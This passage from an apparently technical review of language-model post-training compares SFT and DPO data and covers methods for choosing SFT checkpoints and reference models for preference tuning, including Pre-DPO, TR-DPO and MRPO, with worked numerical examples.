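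The last row of the table shows that imitating the best responses, without any rejected ones, produced almost all of the AlpacaEval gain. But it didn't improve instruction following, and it improved TruthfulQA less than DPO did. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, SFT scored 18.7 on AlpacaEval and DPO scored 20.9.

Pan and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that uses the best responses as the chosen ones but samples the rejected ones from the current policy. It scored 37.6 on UltraFeedback, close to SFT, and their theory explains why. Early in training, DPO gives all pairs nearly the same weight. When the rejected responses come from the policy, the pushes on them average out to zero, because pushing down all of a model's responses in proportion to how often it gives them has no net effect. This leaves the push towards the chosen responses, as in SFT, and a weak pull towards the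 reference.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tajwar and colleagues, who found DPO much better than SFT on UltraFeedback. The quality of the chosen responses may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned on the response that a strong reward model rated best out of five, whereas an ordinary chosen response only had to beat one alternative. The two groups also used different models and measures, so this explanation is uncertain.

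Sencar and colleagues separated the two kinds of data more directly by training three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. All three went through standard SFT and DPO stages. The first version used only the usual data, the second also had about 2,800 of the scholars' answers in its SFT data, and the third had those answers plus about 5,400 preference pairs in its DPO data. Three experts then compared responses to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them.

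| Comparison | First model wins | Second model wins | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data against added SFT data | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Standard data against added SFT and preference data | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Added SFT data against added SFT and preference data | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The new SFT data made a large difference, even though it was only about 0.1% of the SFT examples. The preference pairs were almost 3% of the DPO data, but they added only a small further gain, which could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

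This result does not establish that SFT data is generally better than preference data. In 91% of the pairs, the chosen response was an expert-written answer, and most of the prompts were the same, so the pairs repeated much of what the model had already learned. The learning rate was also 15 times lower in the DPO stage. Finally, no model was trained on the preference pairs without the new SFT data, so the experiment cannot show whether SFT made the pairs more useful.

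The judgments were noisy, with the experts agreeing only slightly more often than they would by chance. The experts had also helped create the data. The models with the new data wrote answers more than twice as long as the standard model's, and longer answers tended to win. Length can't explain the small difference between the two models with new data, since their answers were about equally long.

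### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a strong model improved when trained on pairs of responses weaker than its own, as long as one response in each pair was better than the other. This contradicts the idea that the quality of the chosen responses limits how much a model can improve. Developers have since used the method in released models. The paper attributes the gains to the model learning from the difference between the two responses. It also cites earlier work by Yao and others, who trained on pairs of wrong answers in which one was closer to correct and found gains on a knowledge puzzle and on writing biographies.

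A formula from Pan and colleagues shows how this is possible. Write π_w for the distribution of chosen responses and π_l for that of rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

The chosen and rejected distributions affect the optimum only through their ratio, however good or bad either one is. Suppose 30% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones contain a correct explanation, and the strong reference already gives one 50% of the time. The odds of a correct explanation are 3.9 times as high among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the reference's odds by 3.9, which raises its rate of correct explanations from 50% to 79%. At β = 0.1, the rate would be almost 100%.

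SFT on the same chosen responses would pull the model from 50% towards 30%. Fine-tuning on chosen responses first therefore helps a model that is weaker than its data but can harm one that is stronger.

Pan and colleagues' data are partly consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, training on pairs with a low-quality chosen response still doubled the starting model's AlpacaEval score, although higher-quality chosen responses helped more. On Open Assistant 2, training on pairs with a low-quality chosen response raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 15.2 but lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5, so using such pairs carries some risk.

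Delta learning is consistent with the case for coverage, because it assumes a model that can already give good responses and uses the weak pairs only to indicate which of them to favour. In the example above, a response's probability at the optimum still depends on its probability under the reference. If the reference gave a correct explanation one time in a trillion, the optimum at β = 0.1 would raise this to less than one in a million. An experiment would challenge the case for coverage only if training on weak pairs made common a behaviour that the stronger model had almost never produced before.

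## Experiments with choosing the checkpoint and the fine-tuning data

One SFT run produces many candidate reference models, because developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. They can produce more candidates by starting further runs on different selections from the same pool of examples. They usually pass the best-scoring candidate on to preference tuning, where it becomes both the starting model and the reference. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that researchers have repeatedly refined the tuning algorithms but have overlooked the choice of reference model. Recent experiments suggest that the candidate with the best score after SFT can fall behind lower-scoring ones after further training.

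### Why the lowest validation loss can mislead

Developers commonly hold back some SFT examples and keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is the average −log(probability) per token on those examples. For example, *StageWell* (2026), a paper on a Chinese emotional-support chatbot, held back 1% of the SFT data, kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and then ran DPO.

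Validation loss measures how well a model predicts the exact wording of held-out answers. Suppose an answer can continue in two equally good ways, and writers choose each half the time. A model that gives each continuation a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 at that point. A model that gives one of them 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 when the writer chose it and 4.6 when the writer chose the other, for an average of 2.3. This is more than three times the first model's loss, even though both models always write a good answer.

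Experiments on agents, models that take a series of actions to complete a task, also show that the checkpoint with the lowest loss is often not the most successful one. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), the loss was lowest after the first pass over the data in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint with the highest task success always came from the third pass or later. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares several checkpoints from each of three runs. The loss was lowest near step 600 in all three. One run was most accurate at that point, and the other two at the final step, 1,396. Both papers measured success straight after SFT, so they don't show which checkpoint is the best start for more training.

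### Selecting a checkpoint for preference tuning

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied that question for preference tuning in *Select Before Use*. They found that the choice of SFT checkpoint substantially affects the final model and that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is often a poor one. They attribute this to a conflict between the two stages, because SFT rewards imitation while preference tuning depends on telling better responses from worse ones.

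In a hypothetical preference pair, the chosen and rejected responses each have 200 tokens. Checkpoint A has an average loss of 1.00 per token on both, so it gives them the same probability. Checkpoint B has an average loss of 1.05 per token on the chosen response and 1.15 on the rejected one, so it makes the chosen response e^20 times as probable as the rejected one. A developer who looks only at the loss on good responses would still keep A, because its loss on the chosen response is lower.

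Li and colleagues propose RewardRank, a score that estimates how well a candidate reference already agrees with the preference objective. It requires no training, so a developer can score every saved checkpoint and tune only the most promising. On the recipe behind the Zephyr chat model, the selected reference raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% relative to the baselines, which would take a win rate of 10% to 16.8%. Typical gains are presumably smaller. The starting model and the reference changed together, so either could explain the gain.

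The result is slightly at odds with the earlier measurements, in which ranking accuracy was a poor guide to quality. But those measurements compared very different models, or one model at various distances from its reference. A score that fails in both comparisons could still rank the checkpoints of one SFT run usefully.

*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) gives an explicit rule for a related choice, between checkpoints within a stage of preference tuning. Let a(y) be the average log-probability per token of response y. For each held-out pair, the rule compares the gap between the two responses before and after the update:

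margin = [a_new(y_w) − a_new(y_l)] − [a_ref(y_w) − a_ref(y_l)]

The best checkpoint by this rule has the largest share of positive margins, and it becomes the starting model and reference for the next stage. Averaging per token corrects for length. A developer can't apply the rule to an SFT checkpoint that is its own reference, because the margin is then zero on every pair. Measuring all the checkpoints against the base model would avoid this. The rule also counts a tiny shift in the right direction as much as a large one.

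Scores from a small validation set are noisy under any selection rule. With 200 questions and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would score about 5 points too high. The overestimate is smaller for checkpoints from one run, because they tend to succeed on the same questions. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies selection with limited validation data and includes a signal that needs no labels, the agreement between checkpoints' answers. Agreement favours typical answers, so it seems a poor way to find a checkpoint that still gives rare good ones.

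### Predicting the result of reinforcement learning

There are more experiments on SFT followed by reinforcement learning with checkable answers. In the largest, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on worked mathematics solutions, continued with GRPO and averaged pass@1 over seven mathematics benchmarks. They used no KL penalty, so the SFT checkpoint was the starting model but not a reference.

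Training on the same examples for eight passes gave Mistral NeMo 12B a better SFT score than two passes, but a visibly worse score after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores quickly, probably because those solutions resembled what the models already wrote, but the models then gained less from reinforcement learning. For Qwen3 4B, most selections of SFT data produced a worse final model than reinforcement learning alone. The exceptions were the longest solutions and an equal mix of the longest and the shortest.

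Kang and colleagues looked for better predictors of the final score and chose pass@64 and the loss on held-out solutions. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each prediction and the final result, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| What differed between the SFT runs | Model | SFT runs | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 16 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
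| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Which examples | Llama 3 8B | 17 | 0.69 | Not comparable | 0.94 |
| Which examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 12 | 0.70 | Not comparable | 0.98 |

Pass@1 after SFT is still fairly informative, with correlations around 0.7, so "misleading" is a strong word. It fails mostly when candidates differ in how many times they repeated the data or how easy their examples were. The correlations for pass@64 are high, but each covers only 10 to 17 models. Each final score is also the best from several training runs and evaluations, which favours lucky runs.

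The training schedule may explain why k = 64 works so well. Kang and colleagues drew 16 responses per question in each of three passes, for a total of 48 attempts. Pass@64 is therefore close to the chance that at least one of those attempts would be correct if the policy never changed. A smaller k might work better for a run with far fewer attempts per question.

Held-out loss is useful here, although the agent experiments and Li and colleagues found it unreliable. The results differ partly because the studies asked different questions. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a rising loss went with smaller gains from later reinforcement learning, even while the SFT score was still improving. They therefore use loss alongside the score. They first discard any candidate with both a clearly lower score and a higher loss, then rank the others by pass@64. A developer who wants to forecast the final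 score can run reinforcement learning from a few candidates and fit a line. Kang and colleagues' runs took up to five days on eight GPUs, so skipping some can save a lot of computing time. Loss is not a reliable way to compare candidates trained on different datasets, because it then also reflects how closely each dataset resembles the held-out examples.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found pass@k less dependable. They compared 19 models on logic puzzles, each fine-tuned with a different version of the SFT loss and then trained with identical reinforcement learning. On Qwen3 1.7B, the version that trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned fairly high probability scored highest after SFT but lowest after reinforcement learning. Neither pass@k at large k nor majority voting over many samples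 always predicted the final ranking.

Kang and colleagues kept the SFT loss the same and changed the data, while Zhang and colleagues changed the loss. Pass@k measures whether a model succeeds at least once in k attempts, but not how readily further training changes the model, and a different loss may affect these two properties independently. A rank correlation of 0.95 can also still include a few swaps in the ranking, which matter most at the top.

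### How narrow fine-tuning loses rare answers

Suppose a model faces 100 problems. A common method can solve 90 of them, and only a rare method can solve the other 10. Each method works half the time on the problems it can solve. At first, the model uses the common method in 80% of its responses, the rare method in 2%, and useless approaches in the rest. Narrow SFT on examples of the common method removes nearly all the useless attempts, but it also reduces use of the rare method to one response in 100,000.

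| | Before narrow SFT | After narrow SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the 90 ordinary problems | 40% | 50% |
| Success on the 10 hard problems | 1% | 0.0005% |
| Average success | 36% | 45% |
| Average pass@64 | 95% | 90% |
| Average at the optimum, β = 0.1 | 99.9% | 91% |

The last row applies the formula for the optimum with a reward gap of 1. Narrow SFT raises average success by nine points, so a developer choosing by that score would keep the new checkpoint. But before preference tuning, that checkpoint solves the hard problems in about one of 200,000 samples. The optimum raises its success rate on them to only about 10%, compared with more than 99% for the older checkpoint.

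With plenty of data, SFT can be less destructive than this because it reproduces the distribution of its examples. A method that appears in 2% of suitable examples should keep a probability of about 2%. But if each prompt has only one example response, repeated training on it can keep lowering the loss until the model nearly recites it, even when the dataset as a whole is varied.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in a deliberately extreme case in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a small model whose pretraining data excluded the test questions, on mathematics solutions for up to 32 passes. The success rates are for MATH-500.

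| Checkpoint | Training loss | Token entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| Two passes | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| 32 passes | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

If the training loss is the usual average per token, the model assigns a 200-token training solution a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after two passes over the data and 67% after 32. By the 32nd pass, it has nearly memorized the examples.

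Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Over 200 tokens, an average entropy of 0.184 (in natural units) corresponds to roughly 10¹⁶ equally likely responses, and an average of 0.024 to about 120. Many of the lost responses would have differed only in wording. The loss of useful variety was much smaller, with pass@K falling by 3.5 points. Pass@1 rose by 0.6 points, so tracking it alone would have hidden this loss.

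### Repairing an over-trained checkpoint

Reinforcement learning then improved the over-trained checkpoint less, even with the same procedure. Liu and colleagues tested a repair they call Rejuvenation on that checkpoint before reinforcement learning. It begins by averaging each weight with the corresponding weight of the base model, which halves the change SFT made but keeps its direction.

The second step works on individual neurons. Liu and colleagues run the base model and the over-trained model on the same texts and find the positions where the two models' entropies differ most. They then estimate which neurons contribute most to the over-trained model's confident predictions at those positions, and reset those neurons to their base-model values. They treat the estimates as a way to rank neurons, not as a full account of cause and effect.

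| Starting checkpoint | Mathematics after RL | Other subjects after RL | Average before RL | Average after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 20.0 | 14.1 | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 17.5 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then weight averaging | 19.3 | 14.8 | – | 17.0 |
| 32 passes, then both repair steps | 19.7 | 15.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The repaired checkpoint had the lowest score before reinforcement learning and the highest average afterwards. Weight averaging accounted for most of the improvement. On mathematics, the repaired checkpoint scored slightly below the one from stopping after two passes, so its higher average comes from three benchmarks of science and general knowledge questions. A developer who has saved an earlier checkpoint therefore gains little from the repair. It is more useful when only the final weights are available, though it also needs the base model's weights.

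Applying the repair to the two-pass checkpoint raised the average after reinforcement learning from 17.0 to 17.6. Scores again fell on mathematics (from 20.0 to 18.9) and rose on other subjects (from 14.1 to 16.3). One effect of the repair is to undo specialization, which lowers scores on the specialized task.

Results on a larger model, Qwen3 8B, were mixed. After reinforcement learning on simulated customer service, the over-trained checkpoint solved 70.3% of retail tasks, compared with 78.3% for the moderately trained one and 77.0% for the repaired one. On airline tasks, the over-trained checkpoint did best, solving 19.9%, compared with 16.1% for the moderately trained one and 17.5% for the repaired one. Liu and colleagues describe over-training as harmful on both kinds of task, but their airline figures don't support this.

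They also tried to prevent the damage with an SFT loss that gives less weight to improbable tokens. With this loss, the small model averaged 15.2 after reinforcement learning, barely higher than with ordinary over-training.

### Weighting examples by what follows

Zhang and colleagues change the SFT stage itself. They argue that example solutions from another model often contain steps that the trained model would never continue in the same way. Once reinforcement learning starts, the model follows its own continuations, so practice on those steps is wasted or even harmful. Their method, PEAR, multiplies the SFT loss on each token by a weight based on the rest of the solution. Let π_data be the model that wrote the example. The weight at token t is

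0.999^(number of later tokens) × product over later tokens of π(token)/π_data(token)

Suppose 100 tokens follow a given token. If the trained model gives each of them a probability 1% higher than π_data does, the weight is about 2.4. If it gives each a probability 10% lower, the weight is only about 0.0003, even with the limits that Zhang and colleagues place on each ratio, so the model learns almost nothing from that token.

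The puzzle experiment with PEAR used about 100,000 correct solutions from Qwen3 8B as SFT data. Reinforcement learning then used puzzles from a different collection, and the table gives final success rates on held-out puzzles from that collection.

| Qwen3 base model | No SFT | Ordinary SFT | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7B | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| 4B | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
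| 8B | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

The first two columns show the effect of repairing a weak starting model. Reinforcement learning alone left the 4-billion-parameter model at 8% on the puzzles, and SFT beforehand took it to nearly 50%. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, however, most SFT made a model of the same family and size worse at mathematics after reinforcement learning. The results probably differ because the base model was already good at mathematics and had variety that SFT could reduce, whereas it rarely solved the puzzles.

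PEAR's advantage over ordinary SFT was usually smaller on mathematics. Replacing ordinary SFT with PEAR raised average pass@1 after reinforcement learning from 28% to 33% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model, from 39% to 43% for Qwen3 4B and from 35% to 41% for Qwen3 8B. The exception was a small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, whose average rose from 14% to 39%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this larger gain to the mismatch between that model and the new examples. The comparison has no run without SFT, so ordinary SFT may have made that model worse than it was before.

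A weight based only on the current token lowered the average for three of the four Qwen3 models, which supports the emphasis on the tokens that follow. The method needs π_data's probabilities, which developers don't have for text written by people or closed models. For one puzzle model, using Qwen3 32B's probabilities instead worked as well on pass@1. Replacing half of the correct solutions with failed ones, and training the model away from the failures, improved the puzzle results further.

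It is unclear how to reconcile PEAR with the case for adding rare good responses, because PEAR gives low weight to text that is improbable under the model, which could include the unfamiliar method that a hard problem needs. Kang and colleagues found that short solutions, which were closest to the model's own writing, prepared it less well for reinforcement learning. But they selected whole examples, while PEAR reweights tokens within a given set, so both findings can hold. A solution may be improbable as a whole and still consist of steps that the model can learn to follow.

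### What to curate for

How much average quality a developer should give up for variety depends on how much the later tuning raises the odds of a good response. If tuning multiplies those odds by M, a probability p of a good response under the reference becomes pM/(1 − p + pM). The table compares the gains that remain after tuning from two ways of improving the reference on one prompt.

| M | Hard prompt, p from 0 to 1% | Ordinary prompt, p from 50% to 90% |
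|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 points | 28 points |
| 10 | 9 points | 8 points |
| 100 | 50 points | 0.9 points |
| 22,000 | 99.6 points | 0.004 points |

At the theoretical optimum for β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, M is 22,000. With that much amplification, almost all the SFT data should go to prompts where the model never succeeds, and it only needs to make the model succeed on them occasionally. Real runs amplify the odds of success far less. DPO at that β only doubled the average odds of a win for Liu, Liu and Cohan's Mistral model, and reinforcement learning only doubled the average odds of success on mathematics for the two-pass checkpoint of Liu and colleagues. These averages understate M because they mix prompts of very different difficulty, but M is probably much closer to the top of the table than to the bottom. Average quality therefore still matters, especially before a short or cautious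 preference-tuning stage.

Variety matters within a prompt as well as across prompts. Collecting several distinct solutions to a hard prompt should protect rare methods better than repeating one. Heavy training on a single example response pushes its probability towards one, whereas with four different good responses, the loss is lowest when each has a probability of 25%. This follows from the loss function, but none of these studies varied only the number of responses per prompt.

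The evidence on the number of passes is better, but mixed. In most experiments, Kang and colleagues got better final results from two passes over half the examples than from one pass over all of them. In some Llama runs, however, models trained on unrepeated data scored about 5% lower after SFT and about 6% higher after reinforcement learning. Two passes look reasonable and eight look risky, but the right number will depend on the learning rate and the size of the dataset.

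Preference pairs appear in only a small part of this evidence.

| Choice | What the evidence favours | Later training in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | A score for agreement with the preference objective, over the lowest validation loss | Preference tuning (Li and colleagues) |
| Quality of responses | Better answers, especially where the model is weak | DPO (the scholars' answers of Sencar and colleagues) |
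| Checkpoint or dataset | High pass@k, with held-out loss as a filter within one dataset | Checkable answers (Kang and colleagues) |
| Number of passes | Few | Checkable answers (Kang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues) |
| Difficulty | Long and short solutions together | Checkable answers (Kang and colleagues) |
| Weighting of tokens | More weight where the model would continue as the example does | Mainly checkable answers (Zhang and colleagues) |
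| Several responses per prompt | Distinct good responses | None |

The advice from tasks with checkable answers may carry over best to on-policy preference tuning, which also needs the model to produce responses of different quality. If an over-trained model gives nearly the same response twice, a grader has little to compare. In DPO on a fixed dataset, the response pairs already provide the contrast, so lost variety should slow training less, although responses that the reference model almost never produces remain improbable at the optimum. Kang and colleagues leave DPO to later work. A developer can test this with little compute by running DPO on the same pairs from three or four saved checkpoints and comparing the tuned models on prompts not used in choosing a checkpoint.

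## Experiments with replacing, updating or dropping the reference

The checkpoint experiments changed the starting model and the reference together. In DPO, a developer can also change the reference alone, and its whole influence on a preference pair comes down to one number. Call log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) a model's margin on the pair. It is positive when the model gives the chosen response the higher probability. DPO pushes the two responses apart with a strength proportional to

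weight = σ( β · (reference margin − policy margin) )

The weight is 0.5 when the policy's margin equals the reference's, approaches one when it is far below, and approaches zero when it is far above. A new reference therefore changes how far training moves each pair, but it adds no new responses to the data, so it may help much less than the formula for the optimum implies.

### A stronger model as the reference

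Liu and colleagues tested this with the Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 7B models from their β experiments. They kept the starting weights and the preference pairs but took the reference margins from one of two stronger models: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, or Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table gives the best score across the β values they tried.

| Starting model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
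|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The gain from 16.25 to 20.25 shows that the reference can matter even when the starting model stays the same. But a stronger reference was not always better. With Mistral Instruct as the reference, Tulu's best score was below its starting level, and its output degenerated at every β of 0.1 or less.

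Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must be compatible with the model being trained, probably through a similar architecture or similar pretraining data. Mistral did best with a Mistral reference, and Tulu, which is built on Llama 2, did best with a Llama reference. The two models don't need the same token vocabulary, since Llama 3 splits text differently from Tulu.

This explanation rests on four pairings, and two of the results, Tulu's gain of 0.7 points with Llama 3 and Mistral's loss of 0.9, could be noise. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points for scores in this range on the same benchmark. In the other two pairings, Mistral Instruct helped one model and harmed the other, which fits the compatibility explanation but could have other causes. Liu and colleagues had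 no direct measure of similarity, because the KL divergence between two language models is hard to estimate accurately.

In the successful swap, with Mistral Instruct as the reference, the best β was 1, compared with 0.01 when Mistral was its own reference. At β = 1, the weight on a pair is 0.993 when the policy's margin is 5 below the reference's and 0.007 when it is 5 above. Since margins on whole responses often differ by much more than 5, training mostly raises the policy's margins to the level of the reference's and then stops. This resembles distillation, in which one model learns to copy another, and would explain why the tuned model came close to the reference's score of 20.55 but did not pass it.

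That limits the value of the swap for a developer, since anyone who has Mistral Instruct can use it directly or start training from it. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) started DPO from that model and reached 35.1, although with different preference pairs. A swap makes more sense when the stronger model is too large to deploy, but the only such model in the experiment, Llama 3 70B, gave no clear benefit.

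### A tuned copy as the reference

A developer without a suitable outside model can make a compatible one. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, who are a different group from the one that varied the quality of DPO data, propose the following procedure:

1. Tune the SFT model on the preference pairs with an existing method, such as DPO.
2. Keep the tuned model as the new reference, which they call the guiding reference.
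3. Go back to the original SFT weights and run DPO on the same pairs with the guiding reference.

In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With a guiding reference, the weights differ between pairs from the first step. Suppose the first run raised the margin on one pair by 20 and lowered it on another by 10. At β = 0.05, the second run starts with weights of 0.73 and 0.38 for these pairs. Pairs the model learned in the first run therefore get more weight, and pairs that conflict with the rest get less.

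Pan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. They also tried a guiding reference tuned with SimPO, which uses no reference model. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO, DPO guide | SimPO | Pre-DPO, SimPO guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, after SFT on UltraChat | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
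| Qwen2.5 7B, after SFT on UltraChat | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

Every score rose, by 2.5 points on average. Since Pre-DPO trains twice, Pan and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO for two passes over the data. The two-pass run scored 11.0 and 35.2 on the two Llama models, below Pre-DPO's 12.5 and 39.3, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. They did not run the same check for the SimPO guides, which produced the largest improvement.

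Liu and colleagues had already tried nearly the same thing with Mistral 7B. At one value of β, their guiding reference scored 16.24 and the model they trained against it scored 16.75, a difference well within the noise. At each of the other four values, the trained model scored at least one point below its reference.

The formula for the optimum suggests that Pre-DPO's benefit comes from how training proceeds. As with resets, the multipliers from two exact runs combine, so a single DPO run with 1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂ would give the same policy as Pre-DPO. For the first Llama model in the table, the best values were β₁ = 0.005 and β₂ = 0.05, which are equivalent to one run at about 0.0045, almost the same as β₁. Pre-DPO therefore barely changes the optimum, and a response that was too rare under the SFT model at that β remains too rare.

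Pan and colleagues also tested whether the guide has to be trained on the same preference pairs as the final model. They split UltraFeedback into halves A and B and trained a separate guide on each for Qwen2.5 3B. When they then trained on A, plain DPO scored 11.6, the guide from B raised this to 12.9, and the guide from A raised it to 13.9. On B, the scores were 13.9 for plain DPO, 13.8 with the guide from A, and 14.1 with the guide from B. The guide from the same half gave the highest score both times, which fits their explanation, but the differences on B are too small to count as evidence.

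### Updating the reference during training

Pre-DPO returns to the original weights before its second run. Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), the method of Gorbatovski and colleagues, keeps training the same policy and moves the reference along behind it. It has two versions:

- In a soft update, every training step replaces each reference weight with α times the policy's weight plus (1 − α) times the old reference weight.
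- In a hard update, the developer copies the policy into the reference every τ steps and leaves the reference fixed in between.

The theory of resets supports small repeated moves because they can preserve good responses better than one large move. Gorbatovski and colleagues give a different reason for updating the reference. As DPO raises the policy's margins above the reference's, the weights on the preference pairs shrink and the loss surface becomes flat. If the probabilities of both responses have started to fall by then, with the lost probability going to text outside the dataset, training can do little to reverse this. Copying the policy into the reference returns every weight to 0.5. In a small artificial problem, ordinary DPO increased the probability of sequences outside the data, while TR-DPO reduced it and raised the probability of the chosen responses.

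They then trained Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared each TR-DPO model with an ordinary DPO model on 500 prompts. Each cell gives TR-DPO's win percentage, then its loss percentage, and the rest were ties.

| Model | Dialogue, soft update | Dialogue, hard update | Summaries, soft update | Summaries, hard update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 42.4 / 32.4 | 39.8 / 36.8 | 46.4 / 41.8 | 47.4 / 42.0 |
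| Pythia 6.9B | 35.0 / 40.6 | 39.6 / 37.4 | 40.0 / 47.8 | 49.4 / 41.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 40.0 / 36.0 | 39.4 / 34.2 | 43.8 / 45.0 | 42.0 / 45.6 |

TR-DPO won eight of the twelve comparisons and lost four. With 500 prompts, the gap between wins and losses has a standard error of about four percentage points, so most of these results are compatible with no difference. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose α = 0.6 and τ = 512 on the smallest model, and other settings might suit the larger models better.

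The results on Llama 3 8B look much stronger. After SFT on UltraChat, DPO scored 18.2 on AlpacaEval 2, and TR-DPO scored 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard ones. For the Instruct model, the same three scores were 40.3, 43.5 and 42.8. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper. When Yuan and colleagues ran both methods on the UltraChat model, DPO scored 24.3 and TR-DPO 31.8. TR-DPO still scored 7.5 points higher, but the two DPO scores for this model differ by six points, nearly as much as that gain. On two Mistral models, TR-DPO added only 2.3 and 1.4 points.

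Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether lowering β gives the same result as updating the reference. They trained Pythia 2.8B at several values of β, measured each model's KL divergence from the original SFT model, and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. Ordinary DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same when the divergence was small. As it grew, DPO's scores began to fall while TR-DPO's kept rising, so TR-DPO gave better answers at the same divergence. This is the best evidence that updating the reference has an effect that lowering β does not, although it comes from one small model and an automated judge.

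It is less clear why TR-DPO works. With soft updates at α = 0.6, the reference is on average less than one training step behind the policy. The policy's and reference's margins are almost equal throughout training, so every pair keeps a weight near 0.5. The reference hardly limits how far the policy moves in total, which depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps. Pan and colleagues criticize TR-DPO for its nearly equal weights, since they credit their own gains to unequal ones. But both methods beat DPO, so unequal weights can't be the only way to improve on it.

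Gorbatovski and colleagues applied the same updates to IPO, which trains the model to shift each margin by a fixed amount from the reference. IPO's score on the first Llama model rose from 14.4 to 29.5 with soft updates. A fixed reference had probably limited IPO, since each update allows a further shift. With KTO, another preference-tuning method, the gains on that model were only 0.5 points with soft updates and 2.3 with hard ones.

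### Several references at once

If one reference is weak in some areas, a developer might combine it with others. *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a method called MRPO that puts a weighted combination of several references into the DPO loss. With weights α₁ to α_K that add up to one, the combined reference is

combined probability = 1 / ( α₁/π₁(y|x) + … + α_K/π_K(y|x) )

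This is a weighted harmonic mean, and the smallest probability dominates it. Suppose one reference gives a good response a probability of 1% and another gives it one in a million. With equal weights, the harmonic mean is about two in a million, while an ordinary average would be about 0.5%. Under MRPO's formula, one good reference therefore can't make up for another that almost never produces the response. The harmonic mean comes from a lower bound on the objective. Penalizing the weighted sum of the KL divergences exactly would lead to a geometric mean, which is one in ten thousand in this example and still far below the better reference's 1%.

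A simpler alternative, Multi-DPO, computes a separate DPO loss for each reference and adds them up. The MRPO paper argues that its own loss corrects wrongly ordered implicit rewards faster and slows down sooner on correctly ordered ones.

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, compared these approaches on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. They used seven references of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and four new ways to set the weights, including one based on each reference's accuracy on held-out pairs. On SafeRLHF, six of the seven references, each used alone in DPO, beat every combination. On UltraFeedback, only Multi-DPO with accuracy-based weights did better than these single references, and the original weighting scheme failed numerically within five batches.

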